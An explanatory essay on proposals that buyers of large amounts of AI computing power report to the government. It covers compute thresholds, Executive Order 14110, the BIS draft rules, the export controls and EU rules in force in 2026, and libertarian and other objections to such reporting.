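# Mandatory Government Notice of Large Compute Purchases and the Libertarian Objection

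## Why governments look at computing power

A notice rule is a law that requires anyone who acquires a very large amount of computing power for artificial intelligence to tell the government, but not to get permission. Most versions cover only companies that buy or rent hardware on an industrial scale. The idea came from academic research on AI policy, and by the autumn of 2023 the White House was considering a version of it. Supporters see the rule as light oversight, much like the reports that banks file on large cash transactions. Libertarians object that it lets the state monitor people who have done nothing wrong. Other critics, who share little of the libertarians' philosophy, have different objections.

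### Chips, clusters and rented machines

*Compute* means the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and also the hardware that supplies it. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is the work the model does each time somebody uses it. Both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is given in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second.

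Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, performs about 10¹⁸ operations every second. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation a second, they would need four years to match one second of Frontier's work, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*.

An AI chip is a specialised processor for this sort of arithmetic, sold mainly to data centres. Nvidia, the leading designer, rates its H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second when multiplying matrices at single precision. The rating changes with the precision of the numbers, which is one reason legal definitions in this area are complicated. Analysts use the H100 as a standard unit, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents". The research group Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

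No single chip can train a leading model. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one running at that speed would need about 16,000 years, and a hundred thousand would need about two months. The actual time depends on precision and on how close the chips come to their rated speed, but the scale of the computation explains why developers use clusters, which are large numbers of AI chips with networking fast enough for them to work on one task.

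Most developers rent computing power from cloud providers because, as Egan and Heim point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), building and maintaining a data centre is impractical for all but the biggest companies. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, some 17 times as many as two years before. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

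If a rule covered only chip purchases, the government would learn what chips Microsoft and Amazon have in their buildings but not who trains models on them. To learn that, it would have to cover rentals as well, and the obvious party to ask about a rental is the cloud provider.

### What makes hardware easy to regulate

An AI system also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, and a regulator could in principle track any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for focusing on compute instead. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, and not all of them favoured every policy they described.

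Governments that look at computing power start from the fact that anyone training a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, needs a great deal of hardware. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, and developers paid for it because bigger training runs kept producing better models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

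The rest of the argument is that governments can track and control that hardware. According to Sastry and colleagues, it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI sites have become easier to detect since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew "up to dozens of megawatts". By November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch, a private group that cannot compel answers, works from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. This creates a difficulty for both sides, because a company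 could hardly conceal a giant site from a government that was looking for it, but that government may not need a new law to find one. Satellite images do not reveal who is renting the machines inside or what they are doing with them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that a determined owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building.

Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and multiply by the performance listed in their specifications. A legal duty that applies only above a certain size needs a numerical threshold, and nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team or the quality of an algorithm.

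Economists call a good "excludable" if whoever holds it can keep others from using it. A chip is excludable because it sits in one building and does one job at a time, whereas a published algorithm can spread anywhere. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Excludability makes stronger measures such as export bans and licences workable, but it matters little for a notice rule, which doesn't withhold chips from anyone.

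Finally, very few firms make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, could build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the graphics processors in data centres. Chip design is more varied now, but Epoch AI attributes the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI compute to chips from five companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei), which is still a small number for a regulator to deal with.

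### From research papers to the White House

Sastry and colleagues credit the researcher Tim Hwang with one of the first discussions of compute as a tool for AI policy, in 2018. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI observed that chips come from physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted and built on that remark, proposing an official registry of who holds which chips, updated whenever a chip changed hands. Advanced chips then cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each and already carried serial numbers that were hard to remove. Under the proposal, developers would also declare large training runs in advance, and regulators would verify the declarations by examining stored snapshots of the computation, a method that Yonadav Shavit of Harvard had suggested.

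Much of this needed technology that did not yet exist. As a step governments could take at once, the essay recommended having data centres report very large training runs and check who their customers were. Reporting was therefore the easy, already feasible part of a larger plan in this early literature, which is relevant when critics ask what comes after it.

The idea of checking customers came from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify a client's identity before opening an account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for something similar in AI. On 22 September 2023, Louise Matsakis (2023) reported for the news site Semafor, in *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*, that the Biden administration was considering making such checks compulsory. A provision in a draft executive order would direct the Commerce Department to write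 rules requiring cloud companies to disclose any customer who bought computing resources above a certain threshold. Matsakis compared this with the American law that makes firms report cash transactions over $10,000. The provision was meant to give the government early warning, particularly about foreign customers. If a company in the Middle East began to build a powerful language model on Amazon's servers, the US government would in theory find out.

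OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had been lobbying for a mechanism of this kind. Matsakis also reported the worry that without careful implementation it could amount to "a surveillance program". She argued that better algorithms were quickly reducing the compute a powerful model needed, so any threshold might be out of date by the time Commerce had chosen it. Officials could look for subtler signs of danger instead, but cloud companies would have to spy on their customers extensively to supply them. Under the proposal, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would also be reporting to the government on start-ups that rented its machines to compete with OpenAI. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, objected that a threshold would probably miss facial recognition and other tools with a record of harm, because they need far less compute than language models.

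Egan and Heim published a detailed design the following month. They were concerned partly about a gap in American export controls. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could still rent one, and no rule required American cloud providers to verify who was renting. They preferred reporting to a ban on such rentals, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment but cannot recover an exported one. They also argued that their approach required no trade-off with privacy, since providers already record each customer's usage for billing. That reasoning is incomplete, because a customer may be content for a supplier to hold this information and still object strongly to the government having it.

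The order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 included reporting duties. Supporters still worried about misuse. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) warned that governments could use control of compute to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and wrote that "some things are better ungoverned". They wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone entirely. Belfield nevertheless thought it made sense to track something as rare and powerful as an advanced AI chip. "Governments already track many economic transactions," he said in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the Sastry report. Libertarians would reply that they object to the existing tracking too.

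### Who objects, and on what grounds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes libertarianism as a family of views that treat individual freedom as the paramount political value and coercion as its opposite. Libertarians agree on many conclusions but much less on the reasons for them, and those reasons affect what they can say about a notice rule.

Natural-rights libertarians hold that people have rights to their persons and property before any government exists, and that these rights bind governments as they bind individuals. The tradition runs from John Locke to Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) allowed the state only police, courts and an army. Anarcho-capitalists think even that is too much, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* explains.

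Classical liberals share libertarians' confidence in markets and suspicion of state power, but they accept a larger role for the state, such as providing public goods. Friedrich Hayek, the usual example, based his case more on how economies and legal systems work, and on the results of living under general rules, than on rights that hold regardless of results.

Free-market policy institutes apply these ideas to legislation. The best known is the Cato Institute, co-founded by the natural-rights theorist Murray Rothbard. Analysts at these institutes tend to argue from costs, competition and innovation, and they do not all agree. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, for example, told Matsakis in 2023 that he understood why the administration wanted the information, though the details would matter.

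Three other groups often side with libertarians for different reasons. Civil libertarians care about privacy, free speech and limits on investigation, and many of them do not object to economic regulation as such. Many libertarians are also civil libertarians, so one person may hold both objections. Industry groups worry about paperwork, trade secrets and sales. They are unreliable allies for a libertarian, since Microsoft and OpenAI were among those who asked for customer checks. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, fear that only a few approved companies will be allowed to build powerful systems. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. He was criticizing stricter measures than a notice rule, and his argument does not depend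 on property rights.

These critics differ in which amendments would satisfy them. Tight limits on who may read the reports might satisfy a civil libertarian, and a higher threshold or a shorter form might satisfy a trade association. An open-source developer might be content with a firm guarantee that notice would never become a licensing requirement. A natural-rights libertarian would probably still object after all of these changes, because the duty to report would remain.

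That objection is the hardest to meet by careful drafting. Buying ten thousand AI chips is ordinarily legal and harms no one. A notice rule still requires the buyer to report the purchase, on the ground that a person with so much hardware could build something the government ought to know about. The question is whether the state may require notice of a lawful purchase because of what the purchase makes possible.

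## What a notice rule requires, and how it differs from stronger rules

People who argue about "reporting" compute often mean different things. A critic may picture officials monitoring what companies run on their servers, while a supporter pictures a quarterly form that a dozen companies send to the federal government. Governments and researchers have proposed both, along with several measures in between. The table compares five of these proposals by who has to act, what the government learns and whether it can refuse. They are listed roughly in order of how much they demand.

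| Measure | Who must act | What the government learns | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person who acquires the compute | Who has a large amount of compute, how much and where | No |
| Registry | Every holder, each time hardware changes hands | Who holds which chips or clusters at any moment | Not by itself |
| Customer check | The seller or cloud provider | Who the customer is, if the seller has to pass that on | No, but the seller may have to turn a customer away |
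| Licence | The buyer or seller, before the deal | Whatever the application form requires | Yes |
| Usage monitoring | The operator of the hardware, continuously | What the hardware is doing | Not by itself |

Under a notice rule, the purchase is lawful whether or not an official reads the report, and the only offence is failing to file or filing falsely. Officials can only react if notice is due after the purchase. Requiring notice beforehand gives them a chance to object, and adding a waiting period gives them something closer to a veto. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and then usually wait 30 days, although the agencies must go to court to stop the deal.

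A notice also becomes outdated as soon as the buyer sells the hardware, while a registry stays current because each new holder has to file. American owners of civil aircraft, for example, must register them with the Federal Aviation Administration, and a sale ends the registration, so the new owner has to register again. The 2023 Asterisk essay proposes the same treatment for AI chips, as does Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a US–China agreement.

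Customer checks make the seller responsible for vetting buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, imposed such checks on chip factories in January 2025. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to vet new customers before supplying chips that might be powerful enough to need an export licence, and to report more about their dealings with new customers who seem likely to divert the chips. Where a customer-check rule doesn't require sellers to report what they find, the government may learn almost nothing. But the seller may still have to refuse some buyers, a decision that an official would make under a licensing system.

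Only a licence requirement lets the government refuse a transaction in advance. American export controls have long worked through licences, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required them for advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Usage monitoring tracks what machines do rather than who has them. Large American power stations, for example, continuously measure emissions with instruments in their smokestacks and send the readings to the Environmental Protection Agency. No American rule requires such direct monitoring of AI data centres, though a couple of the rules below come closer than a reader would guess from their titles.

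The order of licensing and monitoring at the bottom of the table is debatable. Licensing restricts freedom more but intrudes less on privacy, so a libertarian who cares most about property and a civil libertarian who cares most about privacy could reasonably disagree about which is the stronger rule.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

The closest the United States has come to a general notice rule for compute was Section 4.2(a) of Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). The section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industrial supplies for national defence, and people disputed from the start whether that statute gave the president enough authority.

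One of the order's duties applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy. These companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests.

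The hardware duty was much shorter. Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report that fact and the cluster's location and total computing power. The order did not mention the price, the seller or the purpose, so a report could have been two sentences long.

Even so, the duty covered more than purchases. Because it applied to companies that "possess" a cluster, a company that had finished building one years earlier also had to report it. The order was less clear about customers who rent machines. A cloud provider plainly possesses the machines in its building, but the order did not define "possess," and a customer renting those machines for three months may not possess them. The government would presumably have learned of such a customer only if the customer trained a large enough model.

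Commerce was supposed to define which models and clusters counted, and to update the definitions regularly. Until it did so, the order supplied interim thresholds. For models, the threshold was training with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster had to meet three conditions together:

- its machines were in a single data centre
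- networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", meaning that a chain of links between two machines was enough and they did not need a direct one
- its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ operations per second.

The networking condition excluded buildings full of machines that could not exchange data fast enough to share one training run. The single-site condition is harder to defend, because a company could have avoided reporting by putting two clusters, each just under the threshold, in neighbouring buildings and joining them with fast cable.

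### The survey and the two drafts

The order told the Commerce Department to require companies to report, but did not impose that duty itself. BIS began with a survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent mandatory questions to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The government thus compelled some answers under section 4.2. But because the survey was addressed to model developers, a company that owned an enormous cluster and trained nothing on it would not have been an obvious recipient.

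A few days later BIS published a draft regulation on cloud customers, based on other parts of section 4.2 that dealt with foreigners renting American machines. American cloud providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and name the customer. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to verify their own customers' identities and record their names, addresses, means of payment, and the internet address and time of each login. The draft combined these duties with a broader identity check on foreign cloud customers, which originated in an order President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, so customer checks in this field have had support from both parties.

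The draft combined a customer check with a duty to report training runs. Although it was aimed at foreigners, providers would have to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign. The reporting duty also required a provider to know something about what its customers were doing. Egan and Heim were right that providers already record usage for billing, but an invoice for chip-hours looks much the same whether the customer used them to train one large model or to answer questions from a million users. To tell these apart, a provider would have to ask the customer or look more closely at the workload.

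BIS proposed regular reports from model developers and cluster owners in September 2024. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out the procedure, which was a good deal more demanding than the two sentences that would have satisfied the order:

1. A person or company with something to report emails BIS by the 15th of April, July, October or January. The notice covers activities planned for the next six months, so an April notice runs to October.
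2. BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for longer.
4. After its last reportable activity, the company sends an email each quarter for seven more quarters to confirm that it has nothing to report.

Because the rule included plans, a company would have had to tell the government about a cluster it intended to buy in five months, when the deal might still fall through and was probably secret from its competitors. This was still a notice rule, because BIS attached no waiting period and no power to block the purchase.

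The questions at step 2 mattered more than the notice. BIS said they "must address, but may not be limited to" training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, safety tests, and other matters of national security concern. The executive order had kept the short hardware report separate from the long list of questions for model developers, but under the text of the proposed regulation, a company that had only bought a cluster would receive the same questions as one training a frontier model. BIS may not have intended this, since its introduction to the draft repeats the order's distinction. A final version could have fixed it with one sentence. As drafted, though, the American regulation required more of these buyers than the simple notice of purchase in the order.

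BIS also revised the definition of a cluster. It closed the gap described above by dropping the requirement that the machines be in one building, and it raised the networking threshold to over 300 gigabits per second. Computing speeds would exclude gains from "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised performance. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in AI arithmetic, would count as two operations.

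BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that complying would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The rule would nevertheless have applied broadly to any citizen or permanent resident, any organisation under American law with its foreign branches, and any individual on American soil, with the threshold excluding nearly all of them. The law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* pointed out that ignoring the rule could have brought civil and criminal penalties.

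The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on storing it, which is a little worrying given that the reporting process was to begin with an email.

BIS wanted to know how many American companies were building advanced models or had the hardware to do so, partly so that the government could decide whether to stimulate development. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers to use. These reasons had little to do with dangerous buyers, and BIS listed misuse by foreign adversaries and terrorists last. The statute it was relying on probably made this unavoidable, but the government's reasons for wanting the information were still broader than the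 ones supporters usually give.

Neither draft took effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, before BIS had issued a final version of either one. The order's instruction to collect reports on large clusters had lasted less than fifteen months, and the survey was the only mandatory collection that BIS described under it.

### How many chips the threshold means

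At an H100's 10¹⁵ or so operations per second, a cluster at the order's threshold needed

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

At $30,000 each, which is within the Asterisk essay's price range for 2023, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, not including networking, cooling or a building. Small businesses don't make purchases that large, and no buyer makes one by accident.

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose they achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, a reasonable figure for a large run. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the time it needs to reach the order's threshold for a model is

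10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

In about a month, a cluster just large enough to require a report could train a model just large enough to require one. The hardware threshold covered owners who could train such a model quickly, but a smaller cluster could train the same model by taking longer. A company with 50,000 H100s would have owed no report on its hardware, and could have passed 10²⁶ operations in 58 days.

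With newer chips, a smaller purchase meets the same legal threshold. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on a comparable measure, so about 44,000 of them reach 10²⁰. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive put the price of a chip of that generation at $30,000 to $40,000, so those chips would cost between $1.3 billion and $1.8 billion. That is less than half as many chips as with H100s, at perhaps half the cost. Someone who bought 100,000 B200s, the number of chips that only just met the threshold with H100s, could reach 10²⁶ operations in 13 days.

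Total holdings have grown too. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using enough hardware to make up 17 threshold clusters, and that the world's stock would have made up 200. BIS expected more companies to pass the threshold and planned to revise the figures, but it would have had to revise them often. If the threshold stays fixed, a rule written for a few of the very largest companies gradually applies to ordinary large ones. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, as Matsakis complained in 2023, so an old threshold can also miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

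Neither the order nor the September draft specified the length of the numbers to use when counting operations, although BIS did specify how to treat sparsity and multiply-and-add steps. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which developers also use for training. A $1.5 billion purchase of 50,000 H100s would therefore have been reportable if operations were counted at 8 bits, but not at 16.

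### What is in force in December 2026

The European Union has a mandatory notice rule, but it applies to models rather than purchases. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission if training a general-purpose model uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. They must do so within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. About 10,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days, so the rule applies to far more developers than Biden's order would have.

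The Commission cannot respond to a notice by forbidding the training run. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, protect it and report serious incidents, unless the developer persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong. The duty to give notice comes from training a large enough model, so it applies to a company that trains one on rented chips but not to a company that buys a million chips and rents them all out.

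President Trump's approach to the most capable models has been formally voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, told officials to design a framework by 1 August under which developers could consult the government about a new model and give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The protections for developers cover confidentiality, intellectual property and how officials may use the model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some in the administration wanted a compulsory scheme but did not prevail, and that two advisers, David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, pushed for a clause stating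 that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new AI models.

It is hard to tell how voluntary the framework is in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished it in August but did not release it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system, while noting that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Either way, the order concerns finished or nearly finished models, so chip buyers have nothing to report under it.

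For hardware, the binding American rules are export controls, which BIS changed twice in 2026. In January it stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and began considering applications case by case. Exporters must certify that there are enough of the chips for American customers, that sales to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese buyer must check its own customers. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are based there.

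This is a licence that includes a customer check and a fair amount of disclosure. It also gives the government a little information about the domestic market, because an applicant must state the total number of units of the chip shipped within the United States, though this total does not identify the buyers.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to rented compute. Since 2009 it had treated cloud computing as outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap by having providers report, but BIS chose to require licences. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of compute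 to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. It largely avoids the ambiguity in Biden's order, because an H100 scores about 15,800 whether one counts at 8 bits or at 16. Twelve million units is about 760 H100s, worth some $23 million, compared with the 100,000 in the order. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A threshold that low is meant to limit what particular foreign companies can rent at all, not to identify companies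 that could train a frontier model on their own. BIS adds together the compute in linked data centres so that an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites.

The November rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and it combines most of the measures in the table:

- Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by companies in the restricted countries.
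- A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt, provided that the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

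BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems" from the licence requirement for remote access. These are the systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption is sensible enough, but it depends on what the customer is running rather than who the customer is, so a data centre that relies on it will need some evidence about the workload. Collecting that evidence is a limited form of usage monitoring by the provider, even if BIS does no monitoring itself.

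The exemption for American buyers in the five countries is the closest thing to a purchase notice in current American law. It lets buyers report a purchase instead of obtaining a licence, which works only because BIS already claims the power to refuse the export. Domestic purchases have no such licence requirement. A libertarian might therefore prefer the exemption to a licence and still object to a domestic notice rule, since it would add a new burden rather than replace a heavier one.

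The United States has no general requirement to report a domestic purchase of AI chips. Export rules apply when chips leave the country or change hands abroad, and the executive order that covered domestic clusters was revoked in January 2025. A law California passed in 2025 regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, not people who buy hardware. An American company that buys 100,000 H100s for a site in Texas in December 2026 can install them without telling the federal government. If it sends a far smaller number to its own data centre in Malaysia, the exporter has to file a report or obtain a licence.

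## The case for notice, and whether a large purchase signals danger

Supporters of notice rules seldom lay out their case as one argument, but most of what they write rests on four claims:

1. The most dangerous AI systems need a very large amount of compute.
2. A government can find out about large acquisitions at little cost.
3. If it finds out early, it can do something useful.
4. It could not learn the same things from a less intrusive source.

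The case for notice depends on all four being true of purchases. Much of the literature defends reports about other things, such as training runs or cloud customers, and those arguments may not justify a rule about who owns the chips.

### The supporters' case

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most careful defence of the link between compute and danger. A model trained with more compute usually makes smaller prediction errors, a model with smaller errors can usually do more, and a model that can do more can usually do more harm. Because these correlations are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They still prefer it as a first filter because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, and a developer using a given method can't reduce it without getting a weaker model. They add that cruder measures should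 trigger lighter duties. This favours notice over stronger requirements, since notice is about the lightest duty a regulator can impose.

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for customer checks is still the most detailed on the burden that notice would impose. A compute provider can convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into total operations without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with internal warnings at 50% and 80% of it. A customer who reached the threshold without completing an identity check would lose access. The check would cover the company's directors, its ultimate owners (including their home addresses and dates of birth) and the general purpose of the work.

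Providers would keep most of this to themselves and report only customers who matched a government profile of high risk. The profile might include companies that were on sanctions lists, had strong links to a country of concern or had unexplained funding. Egan and Heim also listed requests for much more compute than leading models typically needed. That criterion is strange, because it describes any American developer starting work on its next frontier model.

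*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers. Because governments rely on AI companies' own reports, which may be unreliable, it suggested that providers keep records officials could use to check those reports. Providers' existing technical data can probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the work has used. To learn more detail, such as what data went into the model, a provider would currently need access to the customer's code and data.

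Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the best case that early knowledge is useful. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if they ever have to. They see a real possibility that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, and think nobody can predict what it will be able to do. An agency needs years to hire experts and learn to handle secret information, so it should start before the need is obvious. They also expect a well-informed government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency. A libertarian could take this argument seriously, but the reports Winter and Bullock recommend would come from companies that develop frontier models, not from everyone who buys chips.

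Advocates of a chip registry want a record of the hardware itself. Convergence Analysis, a research group writing before the 2024 election, proposed that BIS require registration of high-end chips and reports whenever they changed hands, mainly to reduce smuggling to China. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, proposes a database of the location and owner of AI chips above some speed, mainly to make an agreement with China possible, because neither country would limit its own training while it suspected the other of hiding chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes a worldwide registry among eleven mechanisms for a "Compute Pause Button", which would let governments halt training above a set limit.

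### How far capability still depends on compute

In 2024 the dispute over the first claim was largely about whether a fixed number of operations could stay meaningful for long. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thought it could not. Small models were routinely beating much larger ones. Aya 23, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Nobody had explained why the American threshold should be 10²⁶ operations, and no model then in use had reached it. Hooker recommended adjusting the threshold each year to reflect the models released and combining it with other measures of risk.

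The comparison between Aya and BLOOM is less damaging than it looks, because parameter count alone does not determine compute. A developer can train a small model on far more text than a large one. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds, and they expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. But they agreed that officials would have to keep revising the threshold.

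*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability every year, with estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that takes 100,000 H100s one month to train. Two years later, training a model with the same capability in a month would take about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or 28 at the fast rate. A notice rule would be reasonably durable at the slow rate if it were revised periodically, but close to pointless at the fast rate.

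DeepSeek, a Chinese company, supplied the best-known example in January 2025. Winter and Bullock note that it apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, its state-of-the-art reasoning system. A California bill that was passed months earlier but vetoed by the governor would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, and Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the final run, but even four times $6 million is far below $100 million. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips for that run, roughly a fiftieth of the number that would have triggered a hardware report under Biden's order.

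A developer can also start from somebody else's model. In distillation, it trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than reaching the same level independently. Anyone who downloads openly published weights can fine-tune the model by training it further. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 1% is equivalent to running about 1,000 H100s for a month.

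A model can also outperform what its training alone would suggest if it uses more compute when it runs, either to generate many possible answers or to work through a problem at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could let a model below a training threshold match one above it. It adds that an older model given 100,000 times its usual running compute may not be able to use most of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that rules aimed at running compute would go out of date in the same way as rules aimed at training.

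This last trend is less of a problem for a purchase notice than for a rule about training. As Heim and Koessler note, the cluster threshold in Biden's order covered hardware for running models as well as for training them, so a company that bought 100,000 chips to run a modest model for a very long time would still have had to report them.

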